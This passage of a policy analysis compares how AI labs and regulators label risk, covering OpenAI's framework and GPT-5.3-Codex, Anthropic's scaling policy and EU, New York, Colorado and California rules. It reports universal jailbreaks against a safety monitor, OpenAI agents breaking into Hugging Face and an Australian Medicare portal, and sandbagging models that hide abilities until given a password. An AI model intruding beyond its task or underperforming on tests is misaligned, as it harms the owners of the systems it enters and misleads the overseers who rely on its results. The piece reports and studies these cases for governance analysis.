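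| Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out novel attacks | Exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks |

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company could not release a model that still scored high after safeguards. Under its 2025 rules, it can release a High model once it judges the safeguards good enough. This gave OpenAI less reason to avoid declaring a model High, because the label no longer ruled out a launch.

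In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology. The lighter consequences may have made the label easier to apply. But models were also improving quickly, and the timing fits both explanations.

The 2023 scoring also had a technical flaw. OpenAI got the second score by running the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but anyone who gets around the refusals can still use its full ability. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" when dropping it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, also describes the old treatment of misuse safeguards as "deeply confused" and says the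 new version fixed it. The change of noun therefore removed one way to get a milder label while leaving most of the danger in place.

OpenAI lowered the threshold for Critical in cybersecurity, from all software to "many" important systems, but raised it in biology. A model that could help anyone make a known biological weapon was Critical in 2023, but under the 2025 text that ability alone would make it only High. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework because it decided that persuasion's harms did not meet the new definition of severe. A company that only wanted milder labels would have had no reason to lower the cybersecurity threshold.

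The rewrite also removed the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. A move from low to medium could have shown readers that a model was getting closer to High, and now they have to look for signs of that in the test results.

### The press kept the old word

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Chief executive Sam Altman posted that it had hit "high" for cybersecurity on the company's framework, without adding "capability" or "risk". Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI would not release a model rated "high" risk without safeguards. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) referred to a "high" risk category and a "high-risk model". When OpenAI released Astra in September, Android Central's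 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described Critical capability as a "critical" threat level.

OpenAI stopped defining its levels as levels of risk ten months before the first of these articles, but it kept using the word "risk." Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity and "High risk" in biology.

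These three news articles suggest that changing a word in a policy document may not reduce stigma. Most people learn about a label from someone else's summary, and "high risk" is a more familiar phrase than "High capability". However, three articles are too few to generalize from, and nobody has measured whether customers react differently to "risk" and "capability".

### How GPT-5.3-Codex got its label

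OpenAI expected a model to reach its High threshold for cybersecurity before one did. In November 2025, it reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable in cybersecurity but did "not reach High". The company expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In December, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was preparing as though each new model could reach High.

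To decide whether a model was High, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It matched each skill with a test. OpenAI thought a High model would have to pass all three tests, but a model could pass them without being High because they are easier than real attacks.

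GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI labeled High for cybersecurity. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, but did no better on professional hacking puzzles. On the consistency test, which gave each model three attempts at each of 34 flawed web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had denied GPT-5.2-Codex the High label because it was not consistent enough, so the two models' different labels may be partly due to a difference of about three attempts out of 102.

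Some evidence suggested that the model had not reached High. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on attacks that require planning over many stages, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, and applied the label anyway.

Because of this precautionary classification, OpenAI added automatic monitoring of conversations about cybersecurity and required users who often sought the riskier kinds of help to verify their identity. These measures also burdened honest customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about three-quarters of the answers that the monitor flagged did not belong in the restricted categories.

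OpenAI also published unflattering results about these safeguards. Hired testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past the monitor on all the test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, mainly because such methods were hard to find and it expected to catch people who used them.

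### The dispute over misaligned behavior

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of skipping one of the duties that come with the High label, which is to have safeguards against misalignment (behavior such as deceiving or sabotaging the developer). The accusation also mattered legally because a new California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

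OpenAI replied that the duty arose only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had given the same explanation in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, as saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

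The 2025 framework has four relevant passages.

| Passage | What it provides | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of High cybersecurity capability | A model could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Duties for High cybersecurity capability | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
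| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any category | The Midas Project's |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one way to show that the risk is small enough | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI's best argument is that each duty in the framework exists to address a risk. The only misalignment risk listed under High cybersecurity capability depends on autonomy, so the safeguards would serve no purpose for a model that isn't autonomous.

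But the duty itself isn't limited to models with long-range autonomy. The separate entry on long-range autonomy already requires a misalignment report for an autonomous model that is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity duty would add very little. The appendix is even harder to reconcile with that reading, because it lets OpenAI meet the duty by proving that a model lacks autonomy. That option would make no sense if the duty applied only to models already shown to be autonomous. The text fits the Midas Project's reading better, though the passage on risks makes OpenAI's reading possible.

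If the duty always comes with the label, OpenAI must show that the model is not autonomous or that other safeguards suffice. If the duty comes only with autonomy, OpenAI can go without the safeguards while autonomy is unproven. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It went without the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous, although it had applied the label for hacking ability because it couldn't rule that ability out.

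The evidence on autonomy was mixed. A US government testing center reported that the model was still finding new software flaws after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model had failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's experts judged that it had not demonstrated autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks alone.

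As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of models like this one for five months, and it thought the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on the risks of internal use.

### What happened after the dispute

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI models misbehaved in testing, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard.

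OpenAI had promised to make its meaning clearer in a future version of the framework. In August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, it had named the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document with numbered tiers, as its framework under California law. In that document, OpenAI doesn't spell out the disputed duty and promises only "appropriate" measures to bring risks down to acceptable levels. An outsider would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken that promise.

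OpenAI's safety practices became stricter even as its promises weakened. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. By August 18, it expected its staff to pause a suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. For Astra, it also added an alignment test that a model had to pass before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes testing alignment and closely monitoring behavior as part of internal deployment.

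OpenAI ended up doing much of what the Midas Project had wanted, though not because it accepted the group's reading. A security breach and a more capable model seem to have influenced the company more than the argument over wording did.

### The duty to halt at Critical

Under the Critical label, which carries the strictest requirement in OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

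On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced a pause on work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, while other work continued. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold and the framework update was still only planned.

Whether this satisfied the duty depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI's requirements included stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If those requirements were the standard, work that met them could continue. But OpenAI set them during development, and its August and September announcements describe controls for Astra rather than a general Critical standard. A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI to halt development completely first.

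OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. However, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical label can't explain all of the delay.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

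### Anthropic's numbered levels

Anthropic gave its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) plain, numbered names. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. The ASL-3 safeguards include software that blocks answers that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, as a precaution. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

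Applying the stricter safeguards was cautious, but it made the label less informative. Outsiders can't tell from a precautionary label whether a model has crossed the threshold, much as investors couldn't tell which early reports of "material" cyberattacks described serious ones. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for doing so.

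### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Under the old version, the company had committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level (ASL). The new version drops that commitment and the higher ASLs. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now presents some stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

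Anthropic's main stated reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was competition. It argued that if it stopped development and less careful companies did not, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its second reason was that higher thresholds would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, explain that this could have given a misleading picture of the risk. They report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sets out the company's reasoning at length.

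Anthropic is one of the few companies to have described a bad incentive in its own labeling system. The incentive came from the work the "ASL-4" label would require, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model. The name "ASL-4" means nothing to most customers, so a milder one would not have helped. This is the clearest support from an AI company for the view that the duties attached to a label matter more than its wording.

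Anthropic's argument about this incentive is not an admission that anyone there ignored a crossed threshold, and it suited the company because it supported looser commitments. Staff can resist an incentive, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 when it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. But ASL-3 is not a strong test of whether staff could resist, because Anthropic found its requirements reasonable to meet. The temptation would have been much greater at the next level, where Anthropic thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards.

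Anthropic also considered keeping the names ASL-4 and ASL-5 but defining their safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Loose definitions would have been harder for outsiders to detect than the rewrite, since the labels would have stayed the same.

### Did Anthropic loosen its promises?

Critics saw the rewrite as Anthropic dropping a promise just as it became hard to keep. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote contained an exception for cases where competitors failed to take similar measures. Williams and Freund observe that many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

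They also worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The company will probably face less scrutiny if it reports a high risk and explains why it is going ahead anyway. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds the same pattern across the industry, with companies seeming to set aside commitments that conflict with a launch.

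The removal of a lower threshold deserves more suspicion than the lost pause, because models could have reached that threshold sooner. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic no longer commits to making the written case, although it recommends that the industry make a similar argument.

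In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to continue. The reports also cover unreleased models that could add significant risk. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favorably, partly because of these reports. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused in practice, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would probably break. They still have doubts because the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

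### The acceleration threshold

The new system faced a test within nine months. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review in November, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

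On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold is met if a company either observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

This could be the honesty that the rewrite was supposed to encourage. Under the February policy, reaching the threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan, and it does not treat those goals as hard commitments. The company therefore had less reason to deny that it had crossed the threshold. But it also had new reasons to admit it, because METR had published its assessment five days earlier and investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of an S-1.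 Nobody can tell from one announcement how much each of these factors mattered.

The choice of "expected" over "observed" is equally hard to interpret. The wording is precautionary, because Anthropic applied the threshold before its current models had clearly met it. It also let the company accept the label without conceding that its August report had been wrong about those models. METR's estimate can't be used to settle the question because its baseline differs from the threshold's. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

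The episode shows that Risk Reports, like labels, can understate a danger. METR could challenge the August report because it had access to internal data that ordinary readers don't have.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), the company disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the Critical Capability Level. It said it was speeding up its work on safeguards in response.

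An alert like this lets a company disclose that a model is approaching a risk threshold without taking on all the duties of the full label. OpenAI had to choose between High and no label for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it chose High because it was unsure which applied. Google can report an alert when it is similarly unsure. That makes early disclosure less burdensome, but it could also let a company keep a model at the alert level when it belongs at the higher one. The Gemini case doesn't show which effect is stronger.

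### Candor or gaming?

A disclosure is most convincing when it hurts the company that makes it. Two of OpenAI's disclosures appear candid. It admitted that its internal monitoring was not good enough to support a formal report, which gave its critics some of their best evidence. It also published the successful attacks on its safeguards, with no obvious benefit to itself.

The precautionary labels are somewhat weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted extra burdens when they could have argued that their tests were inconclusive. But labeling a model as highly skilled at hacking also advertises it to people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI launched a program for those customers on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. A company may apply such a label more readily than one that only deters buyers.

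None of these cases is proven reclassification gaming. OpenAI's reading of the misalignment duty comes closest, though the company accepted the harsher label and disputed what that label required. A company that writes its own policy can keep an alarming label, look candid for using it and still reduce the duties attached to it. A cereal maker in Chile could not do this, because it had no say in what followed from a "high in sugar" warning. Counting only how often companies apply their harshest labels would not reveal that the duties had been reduced.

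It is unclear whether OpenAI always meant the duty to depend on autonomy and drafted it badly, or adopted that condition later, when it needed one. An internal document dated before the model's tests could settle this. For Anthropic, the most useful record would show how close its staff thought their models were to the entry-level researcher threshold when the company removed it. Anthropic has acknowledged only that models had "clearly approached" some of its thresholds.

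## How legal labels have affected AI developers so far

OpenAI and Anthropic could rewrite their own policies when a label caused problems, but a developer that dislikes a legal label has to get the law changed, persuade officials that the label doesn't apply, or, where the law allows it, make that decision itself. Most AI laws are so new that far more has been written about how developers will respond to them than about how they have responded. The most useful observations come from a New York City law on hiring software, and they concern employers more than developers.

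### Who decides that a system is "high-risk"

The EU AI Act's "high-risk" label covers both regulated products and listed uses. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, gets the label only if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists the uses, which include education, recruitment and credit scoring.

A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, can conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes this exemption in Article 6(3) as a filter for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review,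 or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

Software that sorts job applications by vacancy could therefore be exempt, but software that scores the applicants could not, because scoring people on their personal traits is profiling.

The provider must document its reasoning for the exemption before it sells the system, show the document to national authorities if they ask, and enter the system in a public EU database. No official has to approve the exemption first, so providers classify their own systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, adds that a provider can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a task among several small models, because draft EU guidelines treat the models as one system if together they influence a listed decision.

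### Disclaimers in the terms of service

The label depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This seems to encourage providers to describe their systems in ways that avoid the label. For example, a company could sell a chatbot for every kind of office work but add a line to its terms of service forbidding its use in hiring.

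The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Disclaiming a use is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively creating a presumption that widely marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut.

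Under the draft, a provider that wants the milder label must write a disclaimer and also remove hiring from its advertisements, demonstrations and manuals. The disclaimer costs almost nothing, but the other changes will lose the provider some customers who wanted the product for hiring. A provider willing to give up those sales is more likely to mean its disclaimer.

The danger may remain, though, if employers use the chatbot for hiring anyway. An employer that changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider under the law and take on the provider's duties. The original company must normally give the employer documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The duties could then fall on an employer that knows little about how the model works.

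The guidelines are not binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also show what officials expect companies to try, but they are not evidence that companies have tried it.

### The fight over the public register

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems that the providers themselves had exempted. The change was in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission expected to save businesses and governments roughly €297 million to €433 million in total. The Commission described the exempted systems as ones that providers used only for narrow or procedural tasks. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster welcomed relief from a "disproportionate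 administrative burden", saying the systems posed no significant risk.

This argument assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and the register exists partly so that others can check whether they do. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), objected on these grounds in January 2026. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* warned that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". A business choosing software could also use the register to check an exempted product before buying it. The two bodies saw the possible damage to a provider's reputation as a point in the register's favor. The EDPB's press release warned more bluntly that providers might claim exemptions "to avoid public scrutiny".

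The developer in the worked example could redescribe its model without risking a challenge. A public register creates that risk, and may also make it stigmatizing to refuse the alarming label. Under most rules, only accepting the label carries a stigma.

The two bodies largely got what they wanted. By March, the Council, which represents national governments, and the responsible committees of the European Parliament had settled their positions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On May 7, negotiators reached a deal that restored the duty to register, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, and the Council did so on June 29. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

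The European Union kept the register in the final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but deleted two items from the information a provider must enter. According to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these were a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and a list of the countries where the provider sells it.

| For a listed system that its provider has exempted | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | 2026 regulation |
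|---|---|---|---|
| Provider documents its assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System appears in the public database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry names the legal condition for the exemption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry summarizes the provider's reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Entry lists the countries where the system is on sale | Yes | No | No |

A job applicant will be able to see that a company considers its recruitment software merely "preparatory", but not why. Lawmakers reasoned that registration remains "crucial" for public accountability and that a shorter entry strikes a better balance, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a weak public explanation would have helped them decide which assessments to request.

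EU chemicals law has moved the other way and now makes companies explain unusually mild classifications.

Nobody can yet count how many AI providers claim the exemption or how many claim it wrongly. The data protection bodies' warning about undue claims is a forecast, as is the Commission's view that simpler rules would not reduce protection.

### Later dates and a narrower label

The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the completion of technical standards, with these dates as the latest possible start, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained in January. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed. They said they delayed the rules because the standards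 and the national authorities were not ready.

Because of the delay, no developer has yet had to comply with the duties attached to the EU's best-known AI label. Companies may have redesigned products or changed their marketing in anticipation, but there is no reliable measure of this.

The new dates also give companies an incentive to launch early. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk duties, but if it launches the tool two months later, it has to meet all of them. Launches might therefore cluster in the autumn of 2027, which would be bunching around a date instead of a technical threshold. Providers of older systems might also put off major redesigns, including some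 that would make the systems safer. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Lawmakers also narrowed the label "safety component". It now covers components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

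Providers have some control over the result of the purpose test, because they determine what their systems are for, but not over the result of the failure test. Suppose a lift company describes its AI as a way to shorten waiting times. If a software fault could also make the lift move with its doors open, that description won't change the result of the failure test. A regulator that wants to prevent relabeling can learn more from a test like this than from the provider's choice of words.

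### How a model gets the "systemic risk" label

The EU's "systemic risk" label already applies, and the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train an ordinary language model is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold, though the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

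A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the label stays. The developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the Commission has designated the model.

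A provider that thinks its recruitment tool is exempt from the high-risk label writes down its reasons and goes ahead. A developer that wants to escape the "systemic risk" label must submit its evidence to the regulator and wait for an answer, so even an unsuccessful challenge gives officials information.

The Commission can still give the stricter label to a model below the threshold, after considering its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach, among other factors. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

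There is no well-documented public case of a developer contesting the systemic-risk label. Companies send their notifications to the Commission, so they may have sent some without the public knowing. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but such a list can't show which companies argued against the label or stopped training just before a model would have qualified for it.

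Indirect signs suggest that large developers have accepted the label. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the EU's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter for models with systemic risk. These companies could not easily have denied that their leading models were above the threshold, so their acceptance is little evidence of how a smaller developer near the threshold would respond.

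### Lawful ways around the Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, tried to predict how companies would reduce their burden under the AI Act without breaking it. They use the word "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. The cost of compliance gives companies a financial motive for avoision, and the paper cites estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% on top of development costs. Heavy fines also give companies a reason to stay within the letter of the law.

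They sort the strategies into three tiers, by how much of the Act a company hopes to escape. In the most ambitious tier, the company tries to stay outside the Act's scope altogether. For example, an AI model outside the EU could score European job applicants for a recruiter, also outside the EU, who sends only a decision back to Europe. The company could then argue that only a person's judgment, not the model's output, had entered the EU market. This argument may not succeed, because the Act's preamble extends the law to output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention.

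A company can also claim one of the Act's open-source exemptions, which remove some duties in order to encourage others to build on the models. A developer could publish a model under an open license but withhold its safety tools, or choose a design that needs hardware few competitors can afford. It would then get the exemption even though others would gain little from the model. The open-source exemptions don't cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk, which are the labels that matter most here.

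The least ambitious strategy is to accept that the Act applies but aim for a milder category. Yew and colleagues' clearest example is "benchmark shopping", in which a developer could run its model on many tests of ability, then show regulators only those on which the model looks unremarkable. Developers have some reason not to do this, since they like to advertise high scores. Benchmark shopping would be easiest before release, because afterwards anyone with access to the model can run the public tests.

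Yew and colleagues also discuss distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model may fall below 10<sup>25</sup> operations but perform nearly as well as the original. Producing such a model would come close to reclassification gaming, though a developer could also do it for an honest reason, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

Yew and colleagues meant to include only lawful conduct, but one of their examples, "sandbagging", fits less well. In sandbagging, a developer tunes a model to do badly on tests. Other researchers have shown that this is technically possible by training models to hide an ability until someone enters a password. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, which was illegal. A developer that deliberately misled EU officials in this way could be fined.

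The paper reports "little documentation" of such avoidance under the AI Act at the time of writing, and it relies heavily on precedents from other fields. After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that escaped the rules. The paper includes only strategies that are lawful, contrary to the Act's purpose and worth the money. These criteria can show which strategies a company might use, but not how many companies will use them.

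The closest thing to a reported observation is that companies have offered schools products described as "general" or "general-purpose". Education is on the high-risk list, so a vague description could help a product avoid the label. The description could also be accurate, since people use the same chatbots for homework, cooking and coding. The Commission's 2026 draft would make a vague description a weaker defense.

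### What happened under New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that uses a neutral label, "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13.

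These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces an employer's judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided in good faith that a manager makes the real decision, or might be ignoring the law. Because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

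The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects members of one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools might be that fair, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

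As with untested AI models, silence can have an innocent explanation, so employers with bad results can hide among those with nothing to report.

Weak enforcement probably contributed, because an employer that expected lax scrutiny had little to fear from staying silent. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

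The New York City case suggests that a neutral name may not be enough. The name carried hardly any stigma, yet few employers came forward. A company that can decide a rule's definition doesn't cover it, with little chance of being checked, can avoid both the name and the duties. The case doesn't show that wording is irrelevant, because the city never tried a harsher name and a bad audit could be embarrassing under any name.

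### Colorado's short-lived "high-risk" label

Colorado's 2024 AI law adopted the EU's term "high-risk" for systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law placed duties on both developers and users of these systems. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the systems.

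Business groups and technology companies fought the law before it took effect. The legislature first delayed its start from February to June 2026. Then, in May 2026, it replaced the law with one that covers "automated decision-making technology" and drops the "high-risk" label.

The change replaced an alarming word with a neutral one, but the legislature also removed some of the duties, including the duty of reasonable care. Companies therefore had good reason to prefer the new law whatever it called their products. As with coal ash, the milder name came with milder regulation. Because the original law never applied, there is no record of how developers behaved under the harsher label to compare with their behavior under the new law.

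### What California requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, attaches reporting duties to two alarming labels. Developers of the most advanced models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models.

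Both categories are narrowly defined. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

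An event in June 2026 shows how much this can leave out. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The table compares what is publicly known about the break-in with the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law.

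| Critical safety incident under California law | Does the Medicare breach seem to fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury | No. The agent broke into a government portal, and there is no known injury |
| A catastrophic risk results in harm | No. The direct effects were minor |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No known injury |
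| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on what the agent did and how |

An AI agent can therefore break into a government's health data without clearly causing a "critical safety incident". Even if the breach did qualify, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. The three-month delay may reflect how open OpenAI is, but it isn't evidence that the company avoided a label, since the label may never have applied.

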